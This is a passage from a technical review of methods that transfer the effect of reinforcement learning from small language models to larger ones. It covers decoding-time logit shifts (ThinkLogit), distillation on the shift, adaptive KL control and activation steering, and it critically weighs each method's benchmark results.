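The results were weaker on the AMC, a harder test. In the autumn 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues report that the shift raised Llama's accuracy from 53.8% to 55.8%, a gain of about half a standard error. Llama's answers grew from 2,400 tokens to 3,200, and some contained self-corrections like the source model's. Self-correction evidently transferred between model families, but it's unclear whether it helped much. The published version gives the MATH500 results instead.

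Matching tokens by spelling can pair words with unrelated meanings. "Now" and "not" differ by one letter, but a shift meant for one would be wrong for the other. Common words usually have an exact match, so this matters mostly for rarer tokens. Numbers could be a bigger problem. If the target has a single token for "128" and the source writes numbers one digit at a time, the source has no equivalent token, and the nearest match supplies a shift meant for a different number. The two models may also split the same text at different points, so the source may be predicting the rest of a word when the target is about to start a new one. Combining predictions byte by byte avoids the need to match tokens, but nobody has compared the two approaches on long reasoning.

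### Training the source on both models' mistakes

The target normally writes short solutions and the source writes long ones, so neither is likely to generate text like the other's. The support condition therefore matters here too. Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the problem by training the source further with direct preference optimisation, and they call the improved method ThinkLogit-DPO.

They had both models answer each of the harder MATH training problems five times. The source was right 65% of the time and the target 43%. They then formed two kinds of pairs:

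- A right answer from the target and a wrong one from the source, to teach the source not to spoil what the target can already do. There were 11,974 of these.
- A right answer from the source and a wrong one from the target, to teach the source to correct the target's errors. There were 43,209 of these.

From the whole pool they drew 10,000 pairs at random. For a right answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻, the training minimises

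−log σ( β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))] )

where π is the source during this training, π_ref is the source before it, β is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. Only 78 million adapter parameters change, and the target stays as it was.

The effect on the combination is easiest to see by splitting the new shift in two:

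new shift = (distilled source − small base) + (preference-trained source − distilled source)

The first part is the old shift, and the second is a correction based on where the two models go wrong.

Average accuracy over the four mathematics tests rose from 39.8% to 41.5%. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 54.1% to 52.4%, which is still better than the target alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the training pairs, which were all mathematical, and suggest that code would need its own pairs. That is plausible, but each change is 1.7 points, about one standard error, so the data don't clearly show that preference training helped in mathematics or hurt in code.

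The ablations, which use sources trained in other ways, are more informative. The table combines results from the first and published versions. The standard error of a difference between two AMC scores is about 4 points.

| Further training of the source | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 19.2% |
| Both kinds of pairs | 63.7% | 21.7% |
| Right and wrong answers from the source only | 58.8% | 21.2% |
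| Only pairs where the source was right | 57.2% | – |
| Only pairs where the target was right | 51.9% | – |
| Imitating right answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9% | – |
| Imitating its own right answers | 55.6% | 20.0% |
| Imitating the target's right answers | 44.7% | 13.3% |

The evidence that the source needs both kinds of pairs is weak, although Zhang and colleagues take the AMC column as proof. The full method scored only 1.5 points higher there than no further training, and on AIME 2025 training on the source's own answers did almost as well as training on the mixture. There is clearer evidence that the wrong training does harm. Imitating the target's answers lowered the AMC score by 17.5 points, to well below the 57.2% that the target gets alone.

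Style may explain much of this. In the pairs where the target was right, the better answer is always a short one from the target, and the worse answer is a long one from the source. A model can learn to favor the better answers just by preferring short solutions, without learning anything about mistakes. The source then loses the long reasoning that made its shift useful. Pairs of the other kind have the opposite bias, so mixing the two makes this shortcut less reliable.

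A source trained on the 32-billion-parameter model's mistakes also helped Qwen2.5-72B slightly more than the original source did. The gains over Qwen2.5-72B alone were 1.3 to 4.7 points, which are again hard to distinguish from chance on these tests.

### Transfer strength and the first 100 tokens

In *RAST*, accuracy barely changed between strengths of 0.3 and 1.5. ThinkLogit is far more sensitive. These are the results that Zhang and colleagues give in the first version:

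| Transfer strength | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target alone) | 57.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 36.6% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 19.2% |
| 1.5 | 41.9% | 13.3% |

Applying half the shift gives much worse results than applying none. Half may be enough to start the target on a long solution but not enough to carry it through to an answer. Unlike the fairly mild RL in the *RAST* source pairs, distillation changes the whole style of writing, so a value halfway between the old and new styles may work badly. Results peak sharply at 1, as expected if the small and large models needed equal shifts, but this comes from a coarse set of values and two small tests.

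In both 2025 versions, the system starts applying the shift after the first 100 tokens, because applying it from the start produced a lot of repetition and gave an accuracy of 50.9% on the AMC, lower than the target's own. Delays of 50 to 200 tokens worked, but with longer ones the target went back to short solutions. The formula in the published version has no delay, yet its scores match the earlier versions' on the tests they share, so anyone trying to reproduce them should probably include the delay.

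This result is strange given the finding that the first two tokens can account for most of the gain from RL. A possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-32B did not learn in pretraining how to continue R1's openings.

### How the combined model fails

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the combination goes wrong, with one competition problem for each.

In the first case, the model sets up the problem correctly but does not find the idea needed to solve it. The task is to consider all the line segments of length 1 that run from one axis to the other, and find a point on a given segment that lies on no other. The segments together trace out a curve, and the solution is the point where the given segment touches it. The model instead derives the same condition in different words for more than 1,000 tokens and then guesses.

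In the second, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last one wins. The model correctly works out that a stack of 21 is a win for the player to move, but then lists 21 among the losing positions. This mistake hides the pattern in the losing positions, which repeats every five numbers. The model stops looking for a rule and works through the stack sizes one by one until it runs out of space.

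In the third, the model keeps a wrong assumption. It has to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. It assumes that the digits in each row sum to 9, when the correct sums are 8 and 19, and derives 18 = 9. It identifies the contradiction but spends the rest of its answer rereading the example in the question.

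In the first and third failures, the target seems to check its work without being able to make use of the checks. The shift makes "Wait" more likely, but the target then has no better approach to try. However, there are no counts of how often each failure happens, and no comparison with the target or the source alone, so the shift may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest weakening the shift when the text starts to repeat, asking for summaries along the way, and giving the model a Python interpreter. They haven't tested these, and weakening the shift partway through could easily make things worse, since a strength of 0.5 did badly.

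### Speed

The combined system generates 7.6 tokens per second, versus 10.1 for the target alone, on the same two 46 GB processors. The source pair adds only about 3 billion parameters, so most of the slowdown comes from running the three models one after another, as in proxy-tuning.

The length of the answers matters more. On AIME 2025, they grew from about 1,100 tokens to about 6,000. At the measured speeds, an answer takes roughly 13 minutes instead of 2, about seven times as long. Zhang and colleagues found that four attempts with the shift solve more AIME 2025 problems than 16 without it, which they call a fourfold improvement in efficiency. But the target alone could make nearly 30 attempts in the time those four take.

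### Steering compared with trying again

In June 2026, Islah and colleagues also ran a small test of whether steering is better than retrying. They collected problems that a supervised fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had failed. They then compared letting that model retry with proxy-tuning, which steers the 1.7-billion-parameter base model using the shift that fine-tuning produced in a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

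On CruxEval, where the task is to predict what a short program does, proxy-tuning solved 35.2% of problems per attempt and retrying solved 19.8%. On GPQA, proxy-tuning solved 12.0% and retrying solved 13.6%. Both GPQA figures are below the 25% that guessing would give, because the test includes only problems the model tends to get wrong.

That selection also makes the comparison unfair to retrying. Islah and colleagues kept only problems where a retry fails at least half the time and some other intervention does better by at least 5 points. Almost any different system would have an advantage on such a set, so the result on code may be weak evidence about the shift itself. Even with this advantage, proxy-tuning lost on the science questions. They call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one pair of model sizes, with a source model that had no RL.

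## Carrying the change by training or through hidden activations

Adding a small model's shift during decoding requires running three models for every token. In July 2026, Feng and colleagues proposed Direct On-Policy Distillation, which instead trains the larger model on the shift so that it can then run alone. Distillation is training one model on the outputs or probabilities of another, and "on-policy" means that the model being trained generates the training text itself.

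### How training on the shift works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The target writes four answers to each problem in a batch, stopping at 2,048 tokens.
2. At every position, both source models read the text so far, and the system computes the RL shift of the target's 16 most likely next tokens, using log-probabilities.
3. It multiplies each token's shift by the target's own probability for that token, which gives the token's weight.
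4. The optimiser makes tokens with positive weights more likely and tokens with negative weights less likely, while a KL penalty of strength α holds the target near its starting point.

This runs for 300 steps by default. No program checks whether the answers are right, and many probably stop before reaching a result.

The three-word example from decoding, in which the large model favoured "so", also applies here. Each of the three shifts is 0.27 lower than before because it is now a difference in log-probability.

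| | "so" | "check" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| RL shift | −0.77 | +1.73 | −0.27 |
| Weight | −0.57 | +0.28 | −0.03 |

The first update lowers the logit of "so", raises that of "check" by about as much, and hardly changes "the". Without a penalty, training would continue until the target almost always wrote "check". The penalty gives training a definite end point, which follows from applying the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised RL at each position, with the shift as the reward. The result is the combination rule with a transfer strength of 1/α. At α = 1, the target should end with "check" at 69%, exactly as if it had received the full shift during decoding. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) makes the same connection between training and decoding.

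Yu and colleagues instead compute the combined distribution explicitly and train the target to match it on text the target generates. Both methods aim for the same distribution at each position, so both reproduce the combination rule's errors on single tokens.

### Copying the small model or using its shift

Ordinary on-policy distillation would train the target to match the small RL model itself. Feng and colleagues compared this with training on the shift that RL produced in the small model. Their target was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. The small RL model was JustRL-1.5B, made by applying RL to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3%, still below the target's. Training the target to match JustRL-1.5B lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the shift raised its score to 63.1%.

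The first result is to be expected, because a larger model that copied the small one perfectly would behave identically to it. Better copying therefore removes more of the larger model's advantage. Subtracting the small base model removes whatever the small models have in common, including the weaknesses that RL didn't change.

The shift also helped other targets, and so did a second source pair, Nemotron-1.5B before and after RL (the trained version is QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B).

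| Source pair | Target | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3% | 61.2% | 39.5% | 44.0% |

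With 32 answers to each of 30 problems, the standard error of a gain is a little over 2 points. All ten gains are positive, and all but the smallest are at least about twice their standard error. Feng and colleagues compared training settings on the same two tests, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

The rows for Qwen3-4B and the 7B model with the JustRL pair are the most convincing, because those targets were already better than the small RL model. QuestA-Nemotron scores 72.5% on the 2024 AIME, far above either of its targets, and the paper doesn't report how well copying it would have worked.

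Feng and colleagues also checked whether the targets were starting to imitate the small RL model anyway. They counted how many of the target's 16 most likely tokens were also among the small RL model's 16 most likely. This overlap rose for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose writing style is similar to JustRL-1.5B's, but stayed lower for the targets that reason differently. Those targets also improved, so the gains don't require close imitation.

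None of these targets has more than 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B is barely bigger than its sources. The largest increase in size from source to target is less than fivefold, compared with about twentyfold in the decoding experiments.

### Is it better than RL on the larger model?

Training Qwen3-1.7B on the JustRL shift took about 4 hours on 8 A100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues say the result is comparable to that of Polaris, a project that ran RL directly on the same model for at least a week on 32 processors, or over 5,000 GPU-hours. However, the 32 GPU-hours do not include the RL that produced JustRL-1.5B.

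A fairer comparison includes the small model's training. Feng and colleagues ran RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and on the 7B version for 1,500 steps each. They took a checkpoint of the small model every 300 steps, transferred each checkpoint's shift to the original 7B model, and compared the result with direct RL on the 7B model after the same number of steps.

| | Hours | Processors | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
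| RL on the 1.5B model | 160 | 32 | 5,120 |
| Transfer to the 7B model | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| RL on the 7B model | 320 | 32 | 10,240 |

Transfer gave better accuracy than direct RL after the same number of RL steps and used about half the computation. The shift taken after 300 steps was weaker than the later ones. From 600 steps on, transfer also gave better accuracy than direct RL for a similar total running time. With Qwen3 models, the shift from 100 steps of RL on a 1.7B model raised a 4B model to 63.5% on the 2025 AIME, matching direct RL on the 4B model.

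If these results hold up, they are better than any from decoding, where transfer nearly always fell short of direct RL. But the 7B model had only one direct RL run, with the same main settings as the small model's run. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours might tune those settings or train for longer. Direct RL can also keep improving the model as long as the checker finds mistakes, whereas a fixed shift can improve it only so far.

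Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on two shifts in turn, with 300 steps on the JustRL shift and then 300 on the QuestA shift. The experiment can't establish their conclusion that different RL runs teach different abilities and that one model can accumulate them. Both shifts come from RL on mathematics, the QuestA shift alone already takes the model to 59.0%, and they never trained the model for 600 steps on a single shift.

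### Reading the shift on the larger model's own text

If the target trained on text written by the small RL model, it would learn what to do in situations it rarely encounters, and little about recovering from its own mistakes. Scoring the target's own text solves this problem. Using only the target's 16 most likely tokens also excludes the extreme ratios that occur among tokens no model would write.

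Training doesn't make the source pair's ratio more reliable after steps that neither small model would have taken, and the shift at "check" still reflects how much checking helps the small model. If checking harms the large model, the training won't reveal it, because no program grades the answers.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on answers of up to about 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. With the 6,000-token limit, the model moved furthest in the direction of JustRL-1.5B but scored worst on the AIME tests, at 45.6% compared with 48.8% for the 2,000-token limit. They suggest that the source pair's ratio is unreliable late in a long answer, where the text is unfamiliar to both small models. The 6,000-token answers also contain up to three times as many training positions, so the model may have changed too much in 40 steps.

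Training on short answers seems to be enough. After the model was trained on the first 2,000 tokens, its predictions had moved towards those of JustRL-1.5B throughout texts of about 16,000 tokens.

### Adaptive KL control

The right penalty strength can't be determined from the source pair, and in tests with fixed values the best α differed between combinations of models. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. After each batch, they average the weights from step 3, then raise α by 1% if the average is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative. They keep α between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to a transfer strength between 0.4 and 2 in the combination rule.

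The sign of this average has a simple meaning. Leaving aside the restriction to 16 tokens, the average shift under the target's own probabilities equals

KL(target from small base model) − KL(target from small RL model)

The average is negative when the target's predictions are closer to the small base model's and positive when they are closer to the small RL model's. In the three-word example, the average starts at −0.31, so the controller loosens the penalty. If the target reached the end point for α = 1, the average would be +0.98, and the controller would tighten the penalty again. Without intervention, the controller steers the target towards a point about equally far from both small models. In the experiments, the average moved towards zero.

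That is a sensible precaution against overshooting, but the theory doesn't imply that the midpoint is best. RL on the large model itself might move it well past that point or leave it well short.

The average shift is also the implicit reward that the target is trained to increase, and a higher value didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. For one combination of models, the runs with more reward were less accurate, while for another, the reward tracked the best accuracy. The target can increase this reward by drifting into text where the two small models disagree strongly. The usual justification for treating the shift as a reward is weaker here because it assumes RL with a KL penalty, and Feng and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their RL runs.

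### Targets above 7 billion parameters

Other groups have since tested larger targets. Yu and colleagues used a 4B source pair to raise Qwen3-8B's average score on four math competitions from 17.0% to 51.8%. Copying the 4B RL model, which itself scored 48.8%, gave 46.5%.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, ran Feng and colleagues' method on three target models, again with a Qwen3-4B source pair. The largest target, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The averages cover seven math tests and five code evaluations. The last column shows results for Hou, Jiang and colleagues' own version of the method.

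| Target | Subject | Before | Copying | Shift | Selective shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Math | 26.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 56.1% |
| 14B | Math | 27.3% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| 30B-A3B | Math | 28.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% | 57.9% |
| 8B | Code | 41.0% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| 14B | Code | 47.7% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| 30B-A3B | Code | 50.3% | 51.9% | 56.4% | 57.5% |

Using the shift worked better than copying in all six cases, which is a useful replication by an outside group. Copying did no harm this time because the target models started out much weaker than the small RL model.

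The 4B RL model scores 56.1% on the math tests and 55.4% on code. The 8B model trained on its shift scores lower on both, and the 14B model scores only a point or two higher. Anyone who already has the 4B model would therefore gain little by training a larger one this way. Neither group ran RL on the larger models, so we don't know how much better they would have scored with direct training.

The shift may have produced large gains mostly by bringing back long reasoning that the targets had already learned. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, in what their developers call thinking mode. Qwen3-4B scores 72.5% on the 2024 AIME in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, presumably with thinking mode on, and 21.6% in those of Yu and colleagues, who switched it off for their target. Hou and colleagues apparently did too. Yu and colleagues mention that the developers had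 also trained models such as the 8B and 14B versions by distillation from a much larger one. With thinking mode on, there was less to recover, and Qwen3-4B gained only 3 to 5 points.

### Leaving out part of the shift

Hou and colleagues' own method reduces or drops the shift at positions where the second half of RL seems to have reversed the first. They saved the small model halfway through RL, which splits the shift at each position into an early part and a late part. They centre both parts, compute their cosine similarity over the target's 16 most likely tokens, and multiply the whole shift by that similarity, or by zero if it is negative. For example, if RL moved by d/2 in each half, the similarity is 1 and the method keeps the whole shift d, but if RL moved by 2d and then back by d, the similarity is −1 and the method drops the shift. The before and after models are the same in both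 cases, so the source pair alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

This added 1.2 to 2.7 points to the averages. On math with the 8B target, assigning the same multipliers to random positions lowered the average from 56.1% to 51.2%, below the 53.5% without multipliers. So it helps to transfer some parts of the shift more strongly than others, which a single transfer strength cannot do.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses a different filter, keeping a token's shift only if copying would push that token in the same direction. This makes sense when the source is the better model. With a stronger target, it discards the shift wherever the target rightly differs from the small model. In Hou and colleagues' math tests, it did worse than the unfiltered shift at all three sizes and worse than copying at 14B.

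A version of this filtered method failed on multi-turn agent tasks. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports that after 20 updates the model's accuracy was 0% on both household and customer-service tasks. In all 800 customer-service attempts, it wrote until it reached the length limit without completing a single tool call. The fault may be specific to this set-up, but the result shows that training on a shift can go wrong quickly without a checker.

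### Which targets benefit

The same small-model shift can in principle serve many targets, which *Proxy OPD* (2026) describes as "explore once, transfer multiple times". In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested how far this holds. Here are the gains in average accuracy over eight math tests, all with Qwen3 models and a transfer strength of 1:

| Source pair | 1.7B target | 4B target | 8B target | Source model's own gain from RL |
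|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | +16.1 | +13.7 | +9.8 | +16.2 |
| 4B | +17.6 | +26.9 | +26.8 | +26.9 |

When the target is the source's own base model, training on the shift reproduces the effects of RL almost exactly. This is a good check on the method, because any shortfall with other target models must then come from the change of model and not from poor training.

The 1.7B shift closes 51% of the gap between the 4B model and its RL-trained version, while the 4B shift improves the 1.7B model slightly more than the 1.7B model's own RL did. Down-scaling also worked better than up-scaling for the helpfulness of chat models, so it seems that a larger model's shift often contains something a smaller model's lacks.

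The 4B shift adds as much to the 8B model as to the 4B model, but the two models start with almost equal scores on these tests, 18.4% and 17.8%, so this result barely tests transfer to a stronger model. With the 1.7B shift, the 8B model ends up scoring lower than the 4B model.

More RL on the source model helps up to a point. Wu and colleagues compared three checkpoints of the 4B model, which had gained 22.1, 26.9 and 32.3 points from RL. The shifts from these checkpoints added 22.4, 26.8 and 28.2 points to the 8B model. The researchers also transferred only the last stretch of RL, from the second checkpoint to the third. This added 25.0 points to the 8B model, although it had improved the 4B model by only 5.4. An earlier stretch, which had improved the 4B model by 4.8 points, added only 9.6. The source model's gain from a stretch of RL therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how much that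 stretch will add to another model.

Qwen2.5 targets gained almost nothing from Qwen3 shifts, although all the models had compatible tokens. Scores for three 7B versions changed by −1.7 to +1.4 points. One of these targets improved on its training problems, but its accuracy on new ones stayed near zero. Wu and colleagues partly fixed the transfer by subtracting Qwen2.5-3B, instead of Qwen3-4B, from the Qwen3-4B RL model. The three targets then gained 2.3 to 6.7 points.

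They take this to show that the subtracted model should match the target's family, but the improvement may come simply from copying the RL model. If the subtracted model resembles the target, the two nearly cancel in the combination rule, and what remains is close to copying the RL model. Copying should help here, since the RL model scores 44.7% and the targets start between about 1% and 7%. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the RL shift itself can transfer to Qwen2.5.

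A difference in family isn't always an obstacle either, since the JustRL shift helped Qwen3 models. The successful targets had all learned to reason at length beforehand. Most of the Qwen2.5 targets hadn't, which may matter more than their family.

### Letting the checker decide

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, raise the more basic objection that the small model learned its shift within its own limits, so following it won't necessarily increase the larger model's reward. They run ordinary RL on the larger model and use the shift only to speed up that training.

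At each token, RL gives a gradient g, which is the direction in which to change the logits. Let d be the direction of the small model's shift, scaled to length 1. The method replaces g with

g + λ (d·g) d

where d·g measures how much of g lies along d, and λ here is the strength of the boost. If g is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and λ is 1, the result is (6, 4). If g is zero, the result is zero too, so the shift can't push the model anywhere that the checker's rewards don't.

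With a 4B source and 8B targets, this method reached the small RL model's accuracy in 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO and then surpassed it. But each update still requires the larger model to generate all its answers and have them checked, and it also requires running the two small models.

The formula gives the same result if d is reversed, because the two minus signs cancel. The sign matters only early in training, when Park and colleagues apply less of the boost to gradients that oppose the shift. Their success suggests that RL changes small and large models along similar axes, but it provides little evidence about whether RL moves them the same way along those axes. Using the shift unaltered requires the correct sign as well.

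### Moving a direction in the hidden activations

All these methods work on a model's output. Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers at every position, called the hidden activations. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, propose that an ability such as mathematical reasoning corresponds to a direction in these activations, and that a simple linear map can carry the direction from one model to another. Their method, called UNLOCK, needs no training and no correct answers:

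1. Run the small model's base and post-trained versions on the same prompts, subtract their activations at the last token of each prompt, and average the differences. This gives one direction per layer.
2. Run the small and large base models on the same prompts. Compress each model's activations to a few dimensions, and find the linear map that best predicts the large model's from the small one's.
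3. Send the direction through the map and add it to the large model's activations at the matching depth whenever it generates a token.

If h is an activation vector and v the transferred direction, the new vector points along

h/|h| + α v/|v|

and keeps the length of h. Here α is the strength of the intervention. In most of their experiments on step-by-step reasoning the best value was between 0.05 and 0.2, which turns the vector by at most 12 degrees.

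This is a much cruder change than an RL shift in the logits, which can differ at every position, because the direction at each layer is the same for any text. But only the large model has to run, and the vocabularies don't have to match.

The best results came from the difference between Qwen3-4B and its base version, applied to Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Test | 14B base | 14B base with direction | 14B post-trained | 4B post-trained |
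|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval Math | 61.1% | 71.3% | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| DeepMind Math | 78.8% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Minerva | 34.7% | 39.2% | 27.9% | 31.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.8% | 39.8% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues emphasise that the steered model beats the post-trained 14B model on AGIEval. The post-trained 14B model is a weak baseline here, since it also scores below the post-trained 4B model on every test. They ran all models without the chat format that post-trained models expect and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, either of which could have lowered the 14B model's scores. The small source model beats the steered one on three of the four tests.

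Other model families gained less. On AGIEval, the direction from a small model closed 24% of the gap to the post-trained model for Qwen2.5-14B, 17% for an 8B Ministral model and 1% for a 12B Gemma 3 model. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method can only bring out abilities that the target model learned in pretraining.

Their experiments on step-by-step reasoning support this. A direction taken from one small model, run with and without the prompt "Let's think step by step", raised Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school problems from 3.0% to 60.1%. The prompt alone raised it to 66.6%. Gemma 2 2B reached only 9.5% with a direction from the 9B model and 13.3% with the prompt. So the direction helped where the prompt did. But these models differ in size and family, and nobody varied only the pretraining, so pretraining's role is an inference.

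The steered models also began their answers with a narrower range of words, often "To solve the" or "Step 1:". In some models, a fixed opening can produce much of the gain from RL, so it would be worth testing whether such an opening could replace the steering direction.

The change in the main experiments is the difference between a base model and its released version, so it reflects all the training in between, not only RL. For the smaller Qwen3 models, that training relied heavily on distillation. An appendix uses some source models that had more RL. Using one of them, DLER-R1-7B, raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on AGIEval from 52.2% to 58.0%, a larger gain than from the 1.5B source. Balasubramanian and colleagues still subtracted the Qwen2.5-7B base model, so the direction mixes the effects of RL with those of any supervised training that came before it.
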